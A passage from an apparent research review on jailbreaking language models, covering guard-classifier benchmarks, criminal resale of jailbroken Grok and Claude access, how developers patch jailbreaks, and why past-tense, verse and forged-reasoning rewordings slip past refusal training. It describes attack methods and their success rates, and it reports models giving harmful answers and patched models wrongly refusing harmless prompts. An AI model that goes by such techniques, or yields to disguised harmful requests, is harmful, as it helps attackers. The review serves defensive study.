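The most widely quoted evidence for this worry is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten freely available safety classifiers, often called guard models, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The public prompts included material from JailbreakBench and the JailbreakHub crawl. Just over half of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as research or ordinary business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8%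 on the new ones.

These figures are accuracy rates, though people often repeat them as detection rates. Accuracy also counts harmless prompts let through as correct results. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that blocks almost nothing will therefore score higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it detects the same small share of harmful prompts in both.

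The last two columns below show the results for harmful prompts alone, calculated by subtraction using Young's other totals. The figures are ranges because the results for the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public set | Accuracy, new set | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
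| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real, but the 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B largely or entirely disappears, because the model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Young's statement that every model got substantially worse on unseen prompts is therefore too strong, although the classifiers with the highest public scores did lose the most.

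Young suspects that some classifiers had seen the public prompts in training, but says the study can't prove it. Many of the public prompts also state their harmful aim openly, while the new ones hide it behind a plausible job, so a classifier might do better on the public set even if it had seen neither. The new set is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and its prompts come from the study itself, in which Young predicted that sophisticated attacks would be harder to detect. A cleaner test would use new prompts in the same style as the public ones. F5 reports that its team saw general-purpose models do substantially better on public attack sets than on fresh variations of them, but gives no figures.

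In a related test, Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) avoided the problem of specially written prompts by using only existing datasets, 18 in total with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin trained simple detectors on a language model's internal activity and compared two ways of testing them. The usual way is to train on part of each dataset and test on the rest. The other is to leave one whole dataset out of training at a time and test on that.

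The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For detectors built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under the usual practice and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but barely changed on another.

Both methods test on prompts held back from training, so memorisation probably explains little of the drop. More likely, the detectors learned to recognise each dataset. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and 11 of the 17 datasets in the final test contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. In those datasets, recognising the source is enough to classify the prompt. However, the drop also appeared in datasets that mixed malicious and harmless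 prompts, and seven standard remedies failed to eliminate it.

*PromptSleuth* (2025) describes an earlier and much smaller test involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers fine-tuned a small Meta classifier until it made no mistakes on an existing dataset. When they changed the content of the malicious prompts but kept the structure of the task, the classifier missed 85 out of 100.

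Chat models show a similar pattern. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 of them on public requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the plain requests, but to about 55% after an AI model rewrote them in unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles. Because this compares plain requests with disguised ones, it can't show how much of the difference came from the models having seen the originals. But when MLCommons tested known attacks on requests from the same source, they produced unsafe answers only 18.65% of the time. The two studies used different models and judges, but the contrast is what we would expect if developers had already trained against the best-known attacks.

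### Copied prompts and resold access

The clearest evidence of misuse concerns people who sell access to jailbroken models. In August 2026, ThreatDown, the business security arm of the software company Malwarebytes, examined one such service in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*. The service, Kriminal.ai, is a chatbot advertised as having no filters, and it costs between $12.99 and $99 a month. According to ThreatDown, Kriminal is a jailbreak of other companies' models, although its operators told potential customers on a cybercrime network that it was not. The operators pay for access to commercial models, add text to every request telling the model to ignore its limits, and resell the answers.

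The best evidence of which models Kriminal uses is in the website's code, which anyone can read in a browser. It lists xAI's Grok as the main model and names a service that supplies models from Mistral and Meta. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot what it was, it answered Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive. Anthropic's Claude is also on the price list, but the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it.

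Kriminal's homepage claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if both numbers are true, that is about eight messages per user. ThreatDown doesn't identify any victims or say where the jailbreak text came from. The case therefore shows that a product is on sale, but not that criminals rely on public jailbreak collections. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that reselling Grok's output breaks Grok's terms of use. As of August 19, Grok's owner had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind the service.

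The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier tool similar to Kriminal, built on Grok and offered on a crime forum in February 2025. ThreatDown found that several other criminal chatbots, including WormGPT and Xanthorox, also depend on legitimate technology companies. The security company Rapid7 describes the same shift at FraudGPT, whose buyers mostly want help with phishing pages and scam scripts.

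There is also some evidence that criminals copy jailbreaks from one another. In July, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Three days later, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that other cybercriminals had begun testing the method and passing it on. There is no sign that the jailbreak came from a research collection.

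Many offers are fraudulent. Claremont Graduate University (2025) warns that some sellers of criminal AI show no evidence that their product works, and that "guaranteed" jailbreak prompts become useless within days to weeks as developers patch them. This may be one reason to sell subscriptions, since a seller who keeps the prompt on a server can replace it when it stops working without the customer noticing.

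Some people who misuse models don't need jailbreaks, because they can get models without effective refusal training. SiliconANGLE cites a ThreatDown count of 6,644 openly published models with labels such as "uncensored", which people downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. Many of those downloads were probably by hobbyists and researchers, so the total is weak evidence about crime. But criminals also sell such models. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos found that it could write malware. A criminal with that option has reason to jailbreak a commercial model mainly when the commercial model is much more capable.

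### What AI agents can do with a library of attacks

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents that had a library of earlier attacks produced stronger ones, mostly by recombining the earlier ones. Agents without the library did much worse, even though they could search the internet.

This result weakens the argument that a library of already public attacks adds no risk, because the library would have made little difference if agents could find and assemble the same material equally well on their own. The result may not apply to forum prompts, however, since the attacks in these experiments require access to the target model's internals.

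Closing the public collections would probably have done little to stop the resale services described above. The text Kriminal adds is an order to ignore the rules, which anyone could write. Closing the collections would also hurt defenders, particularly small companies and academic groups that can't collect attacks from their own traffic. Keeping benchmark test prompts private, however, limits misuse and makes the scores more informative. MLCommons publishes its list of mechanisms and its combined results, and lets authorised reviewers see the rest. Whether individual jailbreaks should be published is a separate question, but on this evidence the case for restricting access is strongest for organised libraries of working attacks and for benchmark test prompts.

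## Does fixing a disclosed jailbreak stop its variants?

Whether fixing a disclosed jailbreak stops its variants depends largely on how different the next attack is from the one the developer fixed. Jailbreakers and researchers often describe patching as an endless cycle in which a developer blocks a prompt, someone rewords it, and the developer has to start again. There is good evidence for this, but in some experiments a single example was enough to block most later variants.

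### How developers make a patch

A developer who receives a report first has to reproduce the jailbreak. Most jailbreaks work only some of the time, so the developer has to run it repeatedly with different harmful requests. These runs also give a success rate to compare with the rate after the fix. One prompt is too little to train on, so the developer can have a language model write hundreds or thousands of similar ones.

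*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the rest of the process in detail, because Sangfor has automated most of it. An update for a new jailbreak technique goes as follows:

1. Staff confirm that the technique is a problem, describe it and collect at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. Language models work out how the technique rewrites a request, then rewrite stock requests in the same way, half of them harmful and half harmless. This produces about 4,000 training examples in five hours.
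3. An AI agent weeds out mislabelled examples and runs the current classifier on the rest. It keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the others. This takes three hours.
4. The system trains a new classifier on these examples and on everything it kept from earlier rounds, which takes six hours.
5. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

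These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of prompts it flags that are harmful. A perfect classifier scores 100. Without the harmless examples, a classifier might see classical Chinese only in harmful prompts and learn to block anything written in it.

The cycle takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs extra corrective training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models generating the training data handled poorly. The cycle starts only when staff confirm a threat, so these times exclude any period when attackers were already using it.

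Testing a patch on prompts like those it was trained on isn't enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommends having human testers attack the system regularly. It also reports that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, so developers need to test the whole system. They need to check for side effects too. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, it checked that the new version still triggered on harmful content and let more harmless work through.

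Patching the main model is harder. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, note that developers typically release major updates only once or twice a year. As a stopgap, they place 50 artificial tokens in front of every input and train only the numbers that represent those tokens, so that the old model imitates a safer one. This adds 0.003% to the parameter count of Llama 2-7B. The patched models came close to the safer ones on measures of toxic language and gender bias, and also improved at refusing harmful requests. The patch is meant to improve safety in general between releases, not to repair one reported jailbreak.

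Fix times for other kinds of attack can be a misleading guide to jailbreaks. OpenAI once took no more than one business day to fix an attack reported by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That attack combined the hijacking of an AI agent with conventional software flaws, which programmers can correct directly.

### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The most famous series of jailbreaks is named DAN, after the "Do Anything Now" character it tells ChatGPT to play. When a version stopped working, users posted new ones, often with version numbers. The basic DAN prompts are the earliest large family in JailbreakHub. Shen and colleagues found none dated after October 11, 2023, and suggest that OpenAI's repeated patches may have ended the family. Jailbreaks in general grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT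 updates with stronger security.

The researchers tried the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, and the results were less clear-cut than the apparent pattern of users answering each patch with a longer prompt. The table shows the share of forbidden questions each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average |
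|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The June update made almost no difference, so users were writing new versions while many old ones still worked, at least on the model OpenAI offered to developers. The ChatGPT website may have had extra filters, and some people probably wrote new versions for fun or status.

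In the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large families now succeeded less than 10% of the time, and on average a jailbreak got fewer answers than the plain question did. The model even refused when the researchers put a harmless sum into the blocked templates. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. It seems to have reacted to the template rather than the request inside it. This is crude but does little harm to ordinary users, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for a sum in that way. However, three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

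Next, the researchers lightly reworded the prompts from the large families by translating them into Chinese and back, having a language model paraphrase them, or adding random typos. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. On average, it took seven to ten rewordings of a prompt to get a higher score than before.

Even with the best method, the average stayed well below March's 68.5%, so about half of the patch's effect remained. But attackers use the best prompt, which rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7% and usually needed fewer than four rewordings to improve on its old score.

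### Retraining a detector every week

In November 2023 OpenAI was updating a safeguard against prompts that had circulated for months. Piet and colleagues tested the effect of updating a defense continually. Their benchmark, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

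They then retrained the detector every week without human help. Each version labelled the week's new prompts, and the next version learned from those labels as if they were correct. Over the whole period, this detector missed about 0.3% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. At the same rate of false alarms, the unchanged detector missed 4.2%. Having people label every prompt gave no further improvement.

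Self-training can reinforce a detector's mistakes. When training started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained with human labels still caught 99.8%.

The attackers in this benchmark were also weak. People wrote all the jailbreaks by hand in 2023, and each fit in a single message. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and wouldn't try to adapt to it.

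The dataset's make-up probably helped too. Most of its jailbreaks are 3,000 examples drawn from 76 JailbreakChat templates, and the researchers chose popular templates more often. A template that became popular in May would therefore recur, and after its first week the detector would usually have trained on it. The result is good evidence that regular updates can keep up with known templates and gradual changes in wording, but much weaker evidence that they can handle a prompt unlike anything in the training data.

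### How much one example can teach

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested variants more directly. They chose six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden subject. For each strategy, they prepared a variant that the defender would not see, such as a different cipher. The defender got one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of it with other harmful requests, and trained an input classifier on the results.

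Averaged over three chat models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for the original strategies and more than 15-fold for the unseen variants. Much of this drop came from training the classifier on the imitations. When it trained only on the original examples, attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations.

The researchers compared five defences. One used a language model to write text patterns that would match the jailbreaks. It worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants than the retrained classifier did. The retrained classifier increased false refusals only slightly, but the test favoured it because it had been trained on harmless queries from the same collection.

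The study is from 2024 and used variants fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try something else after a refusal. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it. They also note that the approach suits harms that build up over many conversations. If a single answer could do great damage, a patch made after the first successful attack comes too late.

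Sangfor's 2026 results suggest that the main finding also holds in a commercial product. Its researchers tested the classifier on published attacks that used the same three jailbreak techniques but were not in its training data. The update for each technique raised the score on the matching attack from 75 to 94 for classical Chinese, from 89 to 98 for role-play and from 77 to 92 for mathematical notation.

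*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that regularly searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and adds their strategies to a reference library, aiming to prepare for attacks before anyone uses them against it. If a jailbreak gets past its input check but its output check catches the harmful answer, it also stores the prompt for future updates. The system could shorten the delay between publication and defence, but it can't help with a jailbreak that nobody has published and that the output check also misses.

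### When the mechanism is new

Updates for known attack mechanisms give much less protection against unfamiliar ones. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly retrained detector on two automated attacks that weren't in its training data. Both attacks attach computer-generated text to a request. Of the prompts that got harmful answers, the detector caught 10% from one attack and 14% from the other.

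Before any update, Sangfor's classifier scored 58 on prompts that hide a request in mathematical notation. Five rounds of training on other threats, two of them jailbreak techniques, raised the score only to 69. A round on mathematical notation then raised it to 97. Training on the first two techniques had evidently taught the classifier little about jailbreaks in general.

Defenders therefore also need ways to detect new attacks. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that identifies jailbreaks by what they do rather than how they are worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected template from the request and tries the template with ten other harmful requests. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attacks, but it did worse than the retrained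 detector on the ordinary jailbreaks in the benchmark.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that flags prompts unlike those it knows and retrains on them. When Sangfor compared it with its own classifier, AdaptiveGuard came fairly close on the three jailbreak techniques but never flagged two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes monitoring changes in the overall mix of incoming attacks, which could give staff a reason to investigate even when no single prompt stands out. All these methods help a developer start on a patch sooner, but they don't produce the patch.

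### What patches do to harmless requests

A patch can also block harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PatchBench* for activation steering, which patches a model by pushing its internal activity towards refusal without changing its weights. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a usable answer to a harmful prompt.

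For each case, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, along with ten harmless prompts. Five of these harmless prompts kept the original's structure but had an innocent aim, and the other five used its most alarming words in an innocent question. After a good patch, the patched model should refuse the original and its harmful variants but still answer the harmless prompts.

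The researchers tested four steering methods on four small models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 points |
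| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 points |

CAST barely changed the test score, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the similar harmless prompts. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this side effect.

The loss of answers to harmless prompts varied widely between models. On the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised the share of harmful prompts refused from 40.1% to 92.5%, while the share of harmless prompts answered fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%. On a small Gemma model, AST cut the share of harmless prompts answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. These figures don't apply to retrained models or updated classifiers, which Canesse and colleagues didn't test.

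Updating a classifier can also reduce false alarms. Sangfor counted role-play among the techniques its classifier couldn't handle. The original version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Training on harmless role-play cut the false alarm rate to 1.7%, and the classifier still caught about the same share of harmful prompts. The harmless examples in the training data may therefore be as important as the harmful ones, because they reduce how often users are wrongly blocked.

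### One template on 23 models

In 2026 an independent researcher published results from testing a single universal jailbreak, which combined known techniques, on 23 models from seven developers. The researcher had begun reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025 and kept the template private. The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An answer counted as a success only if another language model gave it the maximum StrongREJECT score of 1. The researcher tested most models twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. The table shows a selection of the results.

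| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | no reasoning mode |
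| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |

Newer models usually resisted jailbreaks better than older ones from the same developer, but DeepSeek's showed no real improvement. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so people can run copies without any outside filter, and a later patch doesn't reach copies already downloaded. Open weights can't fully explain the lack of improvement, though, because Kimi K3 also has open weights and was much more resistant than its predecessor.

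Jailbreak success rates fell with reasoning on most models, sometimes greatly. Kimi K3 labeled the prompt a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning in at least 86% of cases. But success rates rose with reasoning on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. The researcher read the available reasoning summaries for Gemini 2.5 and found that the model complied with the jailbreak immediately, then used the extra reasoning to add detail to its answer.

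Filters outside the model account for some of the low scores. Muse Spark's service blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak attempts with reasoning off and all of them with it on. About half of the requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 got empty responses, which suggests a filter. Haiku 4.5 returned no empty responses and still scored zero, so its own refusals may have been enough to stop the attacks. But a filter can also return a short refusal that looks like the model's own.

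Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when they came without the jailbreak, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public. It gave no successful answers when the requests were inside the jailbreak template. The jailbreak did worse than asking directly, as with GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

Most of the table compares different models, so it can't show whether a developer patched this jailbreak or built a better model. Grok 4 comes closer to a before-and-after test. It was among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but in more recent tests the template succeeded on 11.2% of requests. Its developer may have fixed this jailbreak or strengthened its safeguards generally, but hasn't confirmed either.

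The scores of zero are also uncertain. If the template really worked on 1.7% of such requests, a run of 179 would produce no successes about one time in twenty. More importantly, the researcher sent every model the same wording, so the scores are only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could reach by adapting the template.

### How far a patch reaches

A patch usually stops the exact prompt that was reported. GPT-3.5's November version stopped most of the old templates, and Anthropic says its retrained classifier blocks the technique reported in Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. If an old prompt still works after a year, the developer most likely hasn't tried to fix it or can't update the copies people are running.

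The method of patching matters most for close variants. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard lost about half its effect when researchers lightly reworded the prompts, whereas Peng and colleagues' classifier cut the success of unseen variants more than 15-fold. The difference probably comes largely from the thousands of imitations in the classifier's training data, though the two studies used different attacks and models. Some variants still got through in both studies, so neither result shows that a determined attacker would run out of variants that work.

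Most new mechanisms require a new patch, so the cat-and-mouse description is right in that sense, and nothing in Sangfor's six rounds suggests that the patching was close to finished. But finding a new mechanism is harder than adding a few typos, and a developer who can patch within a day leaves the attacker much less time to use the new mechanism.

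## Why do new wordings keep getting past refusal training?

A model that refuses a request in one wording will often answer it in another. Researchers have several explanations, each of which suggests a different fix. More than one may be right, because they deal with different stages, from how a model processes a request to how it continues an answer it has already begun.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in training

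*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the starting point for much later work, describes two ways safety training can fail. One is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these goals against each other. For instance, it may contain harmless-looking rules about how the answer has to begin or which words it can't use. If the model follows the rules, it can't give its usual refusal, and once an answer has started in a willing tone, an abrupt refusal is an unlikely continuation.

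The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a very wide range of text, including rare languages and encodings. Its safety examples cover a much narrower range, so the model may be able to read and answer a disguised request that does not resemble anything it has learned to refuse.

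Wei and colleagues tested about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests based on the developers' own safety testing. To check why an attack worked, they also tested versions that changed the element they thought was responsible. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when the prompt told it to start with a willing phrase, compared with 6% when the prompt told it to start with a neutral greeting. Rules that banned the language of refusal succeeded 25% of the time, and the reversed rules never succeeded. With only 32 requests, these gaps amount to five and eight answers, so their exact size means little.

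Encoding both the request and the answer worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the encoded text. In this case, GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to jailbreak. Attackers can also combine simple attacks in more ways than a developer could list, and the best combination worked 94% of the time on GPT-4.

The theory correctly predicts that training a model against one kind of jailbreak won't protect it from other kinds. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted almost all of the role-play attacks. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

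Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because outsiders couldn't inspect how GPT-4 or Claude had been trained. The two categories are also so broad that almost any jailbreak can be assigned to one of them after the fact. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes jailbreaks in verse mainly to mismatched generalisation and those based on folk tales mainly to conflicting goals, but says both probably operate at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model blocks individually. But combining them may also increase the conflict between goals, so a successful attack doesn't show which explanation is right.

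### The first few words of an answer

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training changes little beyond these openings.

The arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ that answer's first token. Then

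P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can bring the probability of a whole harmful response close to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest, given that token, can stay near 1, so a model that does produce the first token will almost certainly go on to produce the rest.

Qi and colleagues tested this by controlling how the model's answers began. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers open with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Anyone running an open model can supply the start of its answer, and some commercial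 services for developers have allowed this too.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why ordinary training barely changes a model's behaviour at later positions in a response. Even an untrained model will probably continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little left to correct after that point. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

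The 2024 experiments used small models, which commercial ones have long since overtaken. The theory of shallow refusal is also better at explaining why a willing opening is so damaging than why an unfamiliar wording produces one. A request in verse doesn't specify how the answer begins, so something else must have made a willing opening more likely.

### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

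Chat systems label each piece of text with its source, such as the user, a web page or the model's own chain of thought. The labels are supposed to determine how much authority the text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models judge the source mainly by how the text sounds, a failure it calls role confusion.

One new attack adds a passage of invented reasoning to a harmful request. Another model writes the passage in the target's usual reasoning style, ending with the conclusion that answering is allowed. In tests on six OpenAI models with the 313 requests in the StrongREJECT set, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The new attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and two open models, and between 17% and 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models.

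Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When Ye and colleagues had a model rephrase the invented reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target's verbal habits, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify the label on a piece of text. The training texts were identical except for their labels, so the probes couldn't learn to recognise style directly. Even so, the probes assigned the invented reasoning an average probability of 79% of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rephrased version.

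The attack worked more often when this probability was higher, succeeding in 9% of attempts in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Half of these attempts used the rephrased text, so the trend partly repeats the earlier result. A more independent test used AI agents. The researchers hid the same command to upload a private file in web pages, varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the probes rated the command more likely to have come from the user.

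The researchers used the probes on only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The theory also covers only attacks in which text appears to come from a more trusted source. It doesn't obviously apply to a user who rewords a request without imitating such a source.

### Changing one feature of ordinary language

Encodings and invented reasoning are elaborate tricks. Researchers have also tested much simpler changes to see how far refusal depends on wording.

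#### Past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. The model wrote up to 20 versions of each request, and the attack counted as a success if any version got an unsafe answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. The extra tries account for some of that increase, but the first version alone worked for 57% of requests. A second judge rated the full attack successful on 65% of requests, rather than 88%.

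Rewording harmful requests as questions about the past raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. Future-tense questions worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. The models may have learned to treat questions about the past as harmless, or their safety examples may have contained more hypothetical questions than historical ones. The attack was weakest on subjects such as harassment and sexual content, where individual words tend to reveal that a request is harmful.

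Although GPT-4o was vulnerable to a change of tense, it resisted an older, well-known and technically sophisticated attack. That attack uses computer-generated strings, which worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o.

The newest models in the study were o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The attack's success rate was 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, but their answers were often less specific, and so less useful to an attacker. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how well the attack works on current models.

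#### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark as verse. They sent each request once in prose and once in verse to 25 models from nine companies, and a panel of three language models judged the answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. Twenty poems written by hand drew unsafe answers 62% of the time.

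"Universal" is too strong a word for these results. When prompts were written in verse instead of prose, unsafe answers rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's. They rose much less for OpenAI's models, from 1.8% to 8.7%, and for Anthropic's, from 2.1% to 5.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. The judges could mark an answer unsafe just for engaging willingly with a harmful request, so some of the answers counted as unsafe may have contained nothing usable.

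In a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which features of verse matter. They tested each feature on one mid-sized open model, Qwen3-14B, by removing it from 30 poems and adding it to 30 matching prose requests. On average, a single change altered the outcome only about 16% of the time.

Adding rhyme to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in those seven cases the rhyming version also replaced typical danger words with synonyms. When the researchers put explicit terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the outcomes changed. We would expect this if refusal training ties refusal to particular wording, as Xue, Qi and colleagues found. But vocabulary did not fully explain the results, and Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the effects of several stylistic irregularities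 add up.

The researchers also recorded which parts of the prompt the model drew on most as it wrote. These patterns distinguished poems from prose almost perfectly, but were much worse at predicting whether an answer would be unsafe. The model evidently detected the poetic form, but this had little to do with whether it refused.

The restyled requests that Galisai and colleagues, from the same laboratory, used in 2026 came from the same benchmark but were not in verse. Each combined one of five other styles with a task such as interpreting a text. Five models took part in both studies:

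| Model | Plain requests, 2025 | Verse, 2025 | Other styles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

The later test is harder because it adds tasks, and of its three judges, one was new and another was a different version of an earlier judge. Even so, a model that almost never gave unsafe answers to poems gave them to a quarter of the requests in other styles. A good score on one unfamiliar style is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the next.

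#### Ordinary persuasion

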